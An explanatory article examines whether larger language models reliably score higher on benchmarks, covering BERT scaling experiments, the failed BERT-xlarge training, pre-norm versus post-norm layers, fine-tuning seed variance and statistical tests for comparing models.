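# Do Larger Language Models Reliably Score Higher on Benchmarks?

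## Model size, depth and what a benchmark score measures

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) usually score higher, and developers have built larger models in response. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann, 2021) traces the growth of well-known systems from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 175 billion in 2020.

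A model with more layers, or wider ones, sometimes scores below a smaller model of the same kind. Its training run may have failed, the test may be so small that chance determines which model scores higher, or some questions may mislead better text predictors more than worse ones. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly precise understanding of what "larger" means and what affects a score.

### From a pre-trained model to a score

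Much of the early evidence on size comes from BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each token becomes a list of H numbers, where H is the hidden size, or width. The lists then pass through L layers, where L is the depth. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from the other tokens into each token's list, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. BERT-base has 12 layers and a width of 768, while BERT-large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024.

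In pre-training, the first stage, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and trained the model to predict them. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. The usual measure at this stage is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both.

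To score a pre-trained BERT on a task, researchers add a thin output layer and fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue training all its parameters on labelled examples of that task. Nine tasks therefore produce nine fine-tuned models from one pre-trained model. Researchers more often test later, much larger models by prompting, which means that they write the question into the model's input and read the answer from its output without changing any parameters. With either method, they compare the answers with the labels item by item, compute a score for each task, and average the task scores. The final number depends on the pre-trained model, but also on the labelled examples, the fine-tuning run or the prompt, the choice of items and the averaging rule.

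### GLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
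| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 | two correlations |
| QQP | whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy on two sections |
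| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a pronoun refers to a given person or thing | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks where one answer is much more common than the other. A model that guesses blindly gets a Matthews correlation of about zero.

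The overall GLUE score is an unweighted average over tasks, so WNLI, with 146 items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. One WNLI item changes the task score by about 0.7 points and the nine-task average by nearly 0.08. The average also depends on which tasks and metrics are included. BERT-large's official GLUE score is 80.5, but Devlin and colleagues report an average of 82.1 because they left out WNLI, which they considered faulty, and used only one metric each for QQP, MRPC and STS-B.

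GLUE is now a historical benchmark. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance on it by paying crowdworkers to label up to 500 test items per task and taking the majority vote of five. After short instructions and 20 examples, the workers averaged 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best score had reached 88.4 by early July. It judged GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress and introduced a harder successor.

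Passing the human estimate on GLUE means less than it seems to, because the system that scored 88.4 beat the estimate on only four of the nine tasks, and the estimate was low by design. Linguistics doctoral students had earlier reached 71.3 on CoLA, against 66.4 for the crowdworkers behind the estimate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) treats human baselines on language-understanding benchmarks as generally unreliable, and finds many of those benchmarks saturated, with little room left above the best scores. GLUE is still useful for its many comparisons between small models whose sizes researchers varied on purpose.

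### Counting parameters

For a model like BERT, a short formula gives the size closely:

parameters ≈ 12 × L × H² + V × H

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Aßenmacher and colleagues derive the first term layer by layer. The attention step uses three matrices, with 3H² parameters in total, to turn each token's list of numbers into queries, keys and values. A fourth matrix, with H² parameters, combines the results. The feed-forward network expands the list from H numbers to 4H and shrinks it back, which takes 4H² parameters each way. Each layer therefore has 12H² parameters. The second term counts the parameters in the embedding table, which stores one list of H numbers for every token.

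| Model | L | H | 12LH² | VH, with V = 30,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 84.9M | 23.0M | 108.0M |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 302.0M | 30.7M | 332.7M |
| BERT of doubled width | 24 | 2,048 | 1,208.0M | 61.4M | 1,269.4M |

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, give 108, 334 and 1,270 million for the same three designs. The formula omits small items such as position embeddings and biases. An exact count of BERT-base in *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) comes to 108,923,177 with a vocabulary of 30,522. For that vocabulary the formula falls short by about half a million, most of it position embeddings. (Devlin and colleagues round the two original models to 110 and 340 million.)

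The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, H, so doubling a model's width adds more parameters than doubling its depth. BERT-base would have about 193 million parameters with 24 layers instead of 12, and about 386 million with 12 layers and twice the width. Most designers change both at once, as Devlin and colleagues did between BERT-base and BERT-large, so we cannot tell from a difference in score which change produced it. A deep, wide model can also have few parameters. Lan and colleagues built one with BERT-large's 24 layers and width of 1,024 but only 18 million parameters, mainly because all its layers share one set of parameters.

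Training compute is another variable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as six operations per non-embedding parameter per training token. A larger model therefore takes more compute to train on the same text, but a model of any size can also be trained for longer. BERT-base gained almost a full point on MNLI when Devlin and colleagues pre-trained it for a million steps instead of half a million. A comparison of models that differ in both size and training length therefore measures the combined effect of the two.

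Scaling laws are formulas that relate these quantities to the pre-training loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, by about 5% for each doubling of parameters when data and training are ample. At a fixed parameter count, the balance of depth and width had little effect on the loss. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a task score counts right answers to one kind of question after further training or a prompt. A lower loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved at what that task requires.

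Aßenmacher and colleagues found this gap in BERT-type models with about 7 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Widening a two-layer model lowered its pre-training loss more than adding layers did. Yet after fine-tuning, a 36-layer model averaged 75.9 on the three largest GLUE tasks, while a wide two-layer model of the same size averaged 72.3. This ranking depended on the number of attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer), since the wide model's average rose to 78.4 when it had eight heads instead of two.

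### The BERT size experiment

The classic evidence that larger models do better on actual tasks is an experiment by Devlin and colleagues. They pre-trained BERT models of different shapes by the same procedure, then fine-tuned each one five times per task with different random choices. They averaged the five accuracies on each task's development set, which contains held-out items that researchers may consult while they work. The parameter counts below come from the formula above.

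| Layers | Width | Attention heads | Parameters | Perplexity | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 44M | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 66M | 5.24 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 66M | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 108M | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 182M | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 333M | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

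Every measure in the table improves with each increase in model size. From the smallest model to the largest, MNLI gains 8.7 points, MRPC 8.0 and SST-2 5.3. The MRPC gain was the surprising one at the time, because that task has only about 3,600 labelled examples and one might expect a large model to gain little from so few. Earlier results had been mixed. One group had found no consistent benefit on tasks from increasing the number of layers from two to four, and another had found that widening a model from 200 to 600 dimensions helped but widening it further to 1,000 did not. Devlin and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning explained the difference, since both earlier groups had kept the pre-trained model fixed and fed its output to a separate system.

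The table is good evidence, with some limits. It holds six models but only five sizes, since the two six-layer models differ only in their attention heads, and those two score 2.6 points apart on MRPC. The gains also shrink as the models grow. Going from 12 to 24 layers at a width of 1,024 adds 151 million parameters but raises scores by only 0.9 points on MNLI and 0.4 on SST-2. The previous step, from a width of 768 to 1,024, changed the MRPC score by 0.2 points, a difference that another set of fine-tuning runs might have erased. The five repetitions cover only fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much a second pre-training run of the same design would have differed.

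BERT-large also beat BERT-base on the GLUE test sets for all eight tasks that Devlin and colleagues reported, by between 0.4 points (on MRPC) and 8.4 points (on CoLA). This comparison is a bit less even because they ran BERT-large several times on the small datasets, where fine-tuning it was sometimes unstable, and kept the run that did best on the development set.

### Four claims about larger models

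"Larger models do better" can mean that they have lower loss, a higher average score, a higher score on every task, or higher accuracy on every item. People easily shift from one of these claims to another, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The claim about loss has the most evidence behind it, provided that training goes well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but no law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16. Small models were more sensitive to these settings, but training can also fail in large models. Lan and colleagues' BERT of doubled width scored worse than BERT-base for this reason.

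Larger models also normally score higher on average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe task performance averaged over many domains as following smooth curves, while individual tasks improve, level off or get worse. An average can hide these differences. In Nangia and Bowman's figures, BERT-large trails the human average by 6.6 points but beats the human score on MRPC, QQP and QNLI.

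Larger models do not seem to score higher on every task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 include tasks with noisy results and tasks where scores improved in a sudden jump that is hard to extrapolate, so larger models did not necessarily do worse on them. The pattern can also depend on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in one study but rose smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices.

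Researchers are still debating how far loss can substitute for task scores. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they share the same pre-training data. Hu and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. They trained a predictor on the losses of individual tokens and each model's earlier scores. It forecast accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve based on average loss. Versions without the token-level detail did worse, so averaging seems to discard useful information.

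No task score can establish the strongest claim, that a larger model does at least as well on every item. On one section of the MNLI test, BERT-base scored 84.6 and BERT-large 86.7, a net gain of 210 items in every 10,000. The scores would be the same whether BERT-large had corrected 210 of BERT-base's errors and made no new ones, or had corrected 710 and got 500 other items wrong that BERT-base had right.

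## A larger BERT that scored worse because its training failed

In 2019 Lan and colleagues asked whether getting better language models was as easy as building larger ones. Early versions of their ALBERT paper included a discouraging example, BERT-xlarge, the model mentioned earlier that has as many layers as BERT-large but twice the width, at 2,048. The team pre-trained BERT-base, BERT-large and BERT-xlarge with the same settings and compared them on the development sets of five tasks. Two of these, MNLI and SST-2, come from GLUE. In the two versions of SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. RACE consists of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams for Chinese middle- and high-school students.

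| Model | Parameters | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108M | 90.4 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 92.8 | 68.2 |
| BERT-large | 334M | 92.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 93.0 | 73.9 |
| BERT-xlarge | 1,270M | 86.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 54.3 |

BERT-xlarge scored lowest on every task, below even BERT-base, which has about a twelfth of its parameters. It scored 2.3 points below BERT-large on SST-2 but 19.6 points below it on RACE. RACE questions have four answer choices, so guessing would score 25. BERT-xlarge scored 54.3, far above that, so it had clearly learned something, but much less than expected for its size.

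BERT-xlarge's score of 54.3 appears only in early versions of the ALBERT paper. The published version omits the model, and its tables list only BERT-base and BERT-large beside the ALBERT models.

### Poor training or too many parameters?

Lan and colleagues plotted the training loss of BERT-large and BERT-xlarge, along with their accuracy at predicting masked words in held-out text. BERT-xlarge was less accurate but showed no obvious sign of overfitting. Overfitting can happen when a model is too big for its training text and memorizes it, which makes its loss low on that text and much higher on held-out text. They concluded that a model this large is harder to train. The accuracy gap appeared in pre-training, so unlucky fine-tuning runs can't be the main cause of BERT-xlarge's low task scores.

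Another reason to attribute the lower score to training is that BERT-xlarge can compute anything BERT-large can. It would make the same predictions as BERT-large if it stored each of a token's 1,024 numbers twice and halved the weights applied to them. Parameter values at least as good as BERT-large's therefore existed, but training did not find them.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, is a more plausible explanation than too few training steps. Lan and colleagues used the same rate for every model size, and a rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one. A shortage of steps is unlikely because all three models trained for 125,000 steps, and larger models normally need fewer steps to reach a given loss. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in next-word predictors of 355 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

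A width of 2,048 was not harmful in itself either. ALBERT-xlarge has the same depth and width as BERT-xlarge, but its layers share one set of parameters, for a total of only 60 million. It scored 74.8 on RACE with the same learning rate and number of steps. Lan and colleagues found that sharing made the changes from layer to layer smoother, although ALBERT models also scored lower once they were deep or wide enough. ALBERT-xlarge also has a different embedding table and one different pre-training task, so we can't attribute the whole difference in scores to sharing.

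### Two positions for layer normalization

Shoeybi and colleagues found another remedy, which keeps all the parameters but changes the order of operations inside each layer. A BERT layer has two sublayers, the attention step and the feed-forward network. Each sublayer takes a token's list of numbers, x, and computes a result, F(x). A residual connection then adds F(x) to x instead of replacing x with F(x), so that information can pass through many layers intact.

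Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean μ of the list, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(v) = γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

The original BERT normalizes after the residual sum, an order known as post-norm:

x' = LN(x + F(x))

The alternative, pre-norm, normalizes only the input to the sublayer:

x' = x + F(LN(x))

In a pre-norm model, x changes only by addition between the first layer and the last, with one extra normalization at the end. In a 24-layer post-norm model, x goes through 48 normalizations.

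This matters because training computes gradients backwards from the output. A parameter's gradient measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. In a post-norm model, the gradient passes back through every normalization, and each one multiplies it by some factor. *SiameseNorm* (2026) attributes the instability of deep post-norm models to this repeated multiplication.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, worked out the size of the gradients at the start of training. In a pre-norm model each layer adds to the numbers on the main path, so their squared size grows in proportion to depth. The final normalization divides by that size, which shrinks the gradients by a factor of about √L. A post-norm model resets the size after every sublayer, so its gradients near the output stay large however deep it is. For the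 last feed-forward network, the gradient is at most of the order of

- H × √(ln H) with post-norm
- H × √(ln H / L) with pre-norm

With 24 layers, the pre-norm limit is lower by a factor of about 4.9. Measurements on translation models agreed with the theory. As the models grew from 6 to 14 layers in each half, the post-norm gradient stayed at about 1.6 while the pre-norm gradient fell.

Large gradients combined with a high learning rate can push the parameters far from good values in the first steps. The usual precaution is warm-up, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, a post-norm translation model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When they pre-trained BERT-base at a learning rate of 0.0003, the post-norm version diverged, while the pre-norm version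 trained well without warm-up.

The difference is also large in deeper models. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, raised the learning rate steadily until training failed. Models with 64 sublayers (equivalent to 32 BERT layers) tolerated a rate of 0.0003 with post-norm and 0.00765 with pre-norm, about 25 times as much. They attribute this to post-norm gradients becoming too small in the early layers. If x and F(x) are about equally large, their sum is about √2 times as large as either, and normalizing it divides the gradient on the direct path by √2. Over the 48 sublayers of BERT-large, that would shrink the gradient by a factor of about 17 million.

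This explanation may not apply to BERT. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) finds vanishing gradients in post-norm decoders, which generate text, but not in post-norm encoders, and BERT is an encoder. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes an alternative to the large-gradient explanation, in which post-norm models depend more heavily on F(x), so small parameter changes cause large shifts in the output.

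None of these accounts fully explains BERT-xlarge, which is no deeper than BERT-large. They give good reasons why a 24-layer post-norm model is difficult to train reliably, but not why doubling the width was enough to make training fail. The limits that Xiong and colleagues derived rise with width, but they rise equally for post-norm and pre-norm models.

### The repair in Megatron-LM

Shoeybi and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the training loss of the two orders in BERT models of 336 and 752 million parameters. Post-norm worked well in the smaller model, which is the size of BERT-large, but became unstable in the larger one. Pre-norm trained stably and reached a lower loss. The team then pre-trained three pre-norm models, the middle-sized one with the same depth and width as BERT-xlarge.

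| Parameters | Layers | Width | Held-out perplexity | MNLI | QQP | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336M | 24 | 1,024 | 1.58 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.30 | 90.9 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| 3.9B | 48 | 2,560 | 1.16 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Perplexity falls and every task score rises with each increase in model size, even though the largest model had completed only 1.5 million of its planned 2 million training steps. The task scores are medians over five fine-tuning runs, except for RACE, where they are the test scores of the run with the median development score. Doubling the width of a BERT-large-sized model raised its RACE score by 4.3 points, whereas Lan and colleagues had seen it fall by 19.6.

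### How much the layer order explains

The two groups' models of this size differed in much besides the new order, so the order may not explain the whole rise from 54.3 to 87.3 on RACE.

| | Lan and colleagues | Shoeybi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 16 GB | 174 GB |
| Training steps | 125,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sequences per step | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Optimizer | LAMB | Adam |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00176 | 0.0001 |
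| RACE questions | development set | test set |

The Megatron model therefore saw four times as many sequences, from a much larger collection of text. The learning rates are not directly comparable, because the two optimizers scale their steps differently. Shoeybi and colleagues also limited the size of the gradients, used smaller starting weights just before each residual sum, and tuned the fine-tuning settings for each model and task. Comparing the two models of BERT-large's size gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter, because post-norm trains well at that size. Shoeybi and colleagues' model scored 83.0 on RACE, 9.1 points higher than the 73.9 scored by Lan and colleagues' model.

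The loss curves are cleaner evidence because they compare pre-norm and post-norm models within one group's set-up. But the largest model they cover has 752 million parameters, about 60% of BERT-xlarge's size, and the task scores are all for pre-norm models. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a post-norm model of 1.3 billion parameters could have trained well with other changes to the training recipe.

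Later work indicates that it could. In *METRO*, Bajaj, Xiong and colleagues (2022) kept post-norm in BERT-type models of up to 5.4 billion parameters and 64 layers, trained mainly to detect tokens that a smaller model had replaced. Their 48-layer model stopped diverging when they lowered the learning rate and limited the gradients more tightly, but it remained poor at detecting replacements until they also gave deeper layers smaller starting weights. BERT-xlarge may have failed in a similar way, without any obvious collapse. With all three changes, MNLI accuracy rose from 90.3 at 184 million parameters to 91.7, 92.2 and then 92.3 at 5.4 billion. At BERT-base's size, they found that pre-norm scored slightly lower on MNLI than post-norm (88.3 against 89.0).

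Changing the layer order is one way to make large BERT models trainable, but Shoeybi and colleagues overstated its importance by calling it critical. It does seem to be the easier way. Lourie and colleagues tried at least 128 combinations of training settings for each order at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and pre-norm scaled better across them, although in one extrapolation post-norm overtook it in much larger models. At equal pre-training loss, the two orders gave similar task accuracy. Pre-norm has since become standard in large language models, although it tends to make the later layers contribute less.

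The large BERT-xlarge reversal occurred with one training recipe, and two quite different recipes produced BERT-type models of similar size that beat their smaller versions. BERT-xlarge was already worse than BERT-large at predicting masked words, a warning sign that researchers can check for before running any benchmark. When a larger model predicts text better than a smaller one but still scores lower on a task, failed pre-training is a much less likely explanation, so better training may not remove every reversal.

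## Random variation in fine-tuning and small test sets

A larger model can also score lower by chance, even if its pre-training went well. One source of chance is fine-tuning. BERT-large can be unstable when fine-tuned on GLUE's small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it several times and kept the best run. Those runs started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values in the output layer.

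A seed is a number that fixes such random choices, and it can affect a score more than model size does. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 10.1 points on CoLA, 6.9 on RTE and 6.1 on MRPC, but only 0.3 on SST-2, which has far more training examples. For comparison, BERT-large beat BERT-base on the GLUE test sets by 3.7 points on RTE and 0.4 on MRPC.

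On RTE and MRPC, the scores fell into two groups. Some runs learned the task, while others scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common label, which is 53% on RTE. A larger model with a few of these failed runs can easily have a lower average score than a smaller model with none.

### Why some fine-tuning runs fail

Researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small training sets and on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in pre-training while it learns a new task. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations with 25 seeds per setting. They counted a run as failed if it did no better than always giving the most common label. They worked mainly with BERT-large because BERT-base showed no instability.

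Fine-tuning on a small training set fails more often mainly because training is shorter. Mosbach and colleagues cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI to 1,000 examples each, and many more runs failed when they kept the usual three passes through the data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full datasets would have taken, only one run failed across the three tasks.

Forgetting did happen in failed runs, mostly in about the top 10 of the 24 layers. But these runs had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss from giving two labels equal probability. The gradients in the lower layers had become tiny, so those layers barely changed while the top ones changed a lot. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that training failed first and caused the forgetting.

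Part of the trouble came from the optimizer, Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the average of the squares takes much longer to reach a realistic level. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so the early steps come out too large. The standard version corrects for this by multiplying step t by

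√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

Devlin and colleagues' version left this correction out. With 16 examples per step, three passes through RTE take 468 steps. The correction would have multiplied the step size by a factor of 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.61 at step 468, so the uncorrected steps were about 6.5 times too large at step 10 and still 1.6 times too large at the end. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the factor is close to 1 for most of the run, which helps explain why fine-tuning on large datasets is more stable.

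*Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2020) measured the effect of the correction with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. On RTE, 48% of the runs without the correction scored below 55%. Adding it greatly reduced the spread between runs on all four tasks.

### How well the repairs work

To fix this, Mosbach and colleagues restore the correction, keep the learning rate low (0.00002) and train for 20 passes instead of three. The table gives the mean development score over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

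| Task | Original recipe | Repaired recipe |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The average RTE run with the original recipe scored lower than always giving the most common label would. Probably none of the 25 RTE runs with the repaired recipe failed, since a single score of 53 would have raised the standard deviation above 2.7.

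Zhang and colleagues also restored the correction, and before fine-tuning they reset between one and six of BERT-large's top layers to random values. Over 20 seeds, the reset raised the mean RTE score from 69.5 to 72.6. Longer training without the reset raised it to 72.3, and the two together raised it to 73.1, so combining them added little. They report that failed runs disappeared. On CoLA, however, longer training lowered the mean slightly, from 63.0 to 62.4.

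Some variation remains after these fixes. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on the development set. If two models each have a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs on RTE, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

### Seed noise in later models

The repairs have not ended the problem. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has BERT-large's size and design but improved pre-training, on 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 18.22 points on RTE and 0.07 points on QQP. The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives the standard deviation.

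RTE is part of both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and the 18.22 comes from the SuperGLUE version. On the GLUE version, the standard deviation was only 0.47, so the contrast with QQP probably isn't explained by training set size alone, though QQP has about 150 times as many training examples. The main difference in settings between the two versions was the learning rate, which was 0.00002 for SuperGLUE and 0.00001 for GLUE. Two of the five runs at the higher rate probably failed, since three scores near 84 and two near 48 would give roughly the mean of 69.6 and the spread that Zhou and colleagues found.

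An experiment in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) supports this reading. Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate to 0.00005 for BERT-large and 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed, even with the corrected version of Adam. The instability still appears in *Persuasion Index* (2026), which reports an accuracy of 69.7 with a standard deviation of 13.9 points for RoBERTa over 10 seeds on one dataset.

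Much larger models can also vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 36-billion-parameter model, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 items. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and the score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. The team had spent several weeks building new training data to fix smaller differences before they thought of changing only the seed.

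### The standard error of a score

Suppose that every fine-tuning run gave exactly the same model. Its score would still depend on which items happened to be in the test. If a model has a probability p of answering a random item correctly, the standard error of its accuracy on n items is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

RTE's development set has 277 items. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. SST-2's development set has 872 items, and for a model that gets 93% right, the standard error is 0.9 points. About 95% of the time, a model's measured accuracy will be within two standard errors of its true accuracy (its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items), so an RTE score of 70 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 65 to 75.

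The formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, but it works well in practice. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeatedly resampled the data for several tasks, including BERT on RTE and SST-2, and found a spread close to what the formula predicts. The starting values usually caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data. They used settings under which models trained reasonably well, but when many runs fail, seeds can matter more than items, as in Dodge and colleagues' RTE runs.

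Running more seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. Zhang and colleagues tested on half of RTE's development set, about 139 items, so their gain of 3.1 points from resetting the top layers is about four items. With 20 seeds per setting, the gain is fairly certain for those 139 items but much less certain for RTE questions in general.

### Comparing two models on the same items

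If two models took different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times that of either score. Two models near 70 on RTE would then have to differ by almost 8 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. But models normally answer the same items, which allows a paired test such as McNemar's. It uses only the items on which the models disagree, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which model is better.

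Say that a smaller model gets 194 of the 277 RTE items right (70.0%) and a larger one gets 186 right (67.1%). They disagree on 40 items, of which only the smaller model gets 24 right and only the larger gets 16. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between these counts, divided by their sum:

(24 − 16)² / (24 + 16) = 1.6

This is well below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Two equally good models would split 40 disagreements at least this unevenly about 27% of the time. If the models had disagreed on only 10 items, with a split of 9 to 1, the scores could have been the same but the probability would be about 2%. Published scores alone therefore can't settle whether a small reversal is significant, and researchers need the answers to each item. (Forty disagreements is a realistic number, because even two RoBERTa-large runs that differed only in the seed disagreed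 on about 20 items in Zhou and colleagues' GLUE version of RTE.)

By the same reasoning, if the larger model is truly better by one point and the two models disagree on about 40 of 277 items, the smaller model will still score higher about a third of the time.

GLUE's test sets are larger than its development sets, but several are still too small for the differences people want to measure. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best models of May 2020 that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. It was 5.26 points on WNLI, 1.62 on MRPC, 1.23 on RTE and 1.02 on SST-2, but only 0.11 on QQP. Published papers claimed average improvements of 0.63 points on MRPC and 0.57 on SST-2, well below what those test sets can reliably detect.

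### Current models that answer prompts

Most tests of current models involve no fine-tuning for the task, so they avoid that source of noise. But these models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each on mathematics tests. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest swings on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, competition tests of 30 and 40 questions. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least 10 runs.

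The variation was smaller but still present in 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) evaluated one 4-billion-parameter model six times on AIME 2025 and got scores from 20.4% to 23.3%. Scores also vary on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real software bugs, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences led to different ways of solving it. The variation persisted even when the models always picked the most probable word.

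In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. Two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, must therefore differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. On most tests, random variation in a model's answers added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question makes comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 in a paired comparison with averaging.

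### Mean, median and best run

When scores vary between runs of the same model, the choice of summary statistic can determine which size scores higher. Suppose that a larger model scores 72 in 80% of its runs and fails in the rest, scoring 53, while a smaller model always scores 69. Over many runs, the larger model has a lower mean (68.2) but a higher median and maximum (both 72). With only a few runs, the result also depends on chance.

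| What the researchers report | Chance that the larger model wins |
|---|---|
| One run | 80% |
| Mean of five runs | 33% |
| Median of five runs | 94% |
| Best of five runs | 99.97% |

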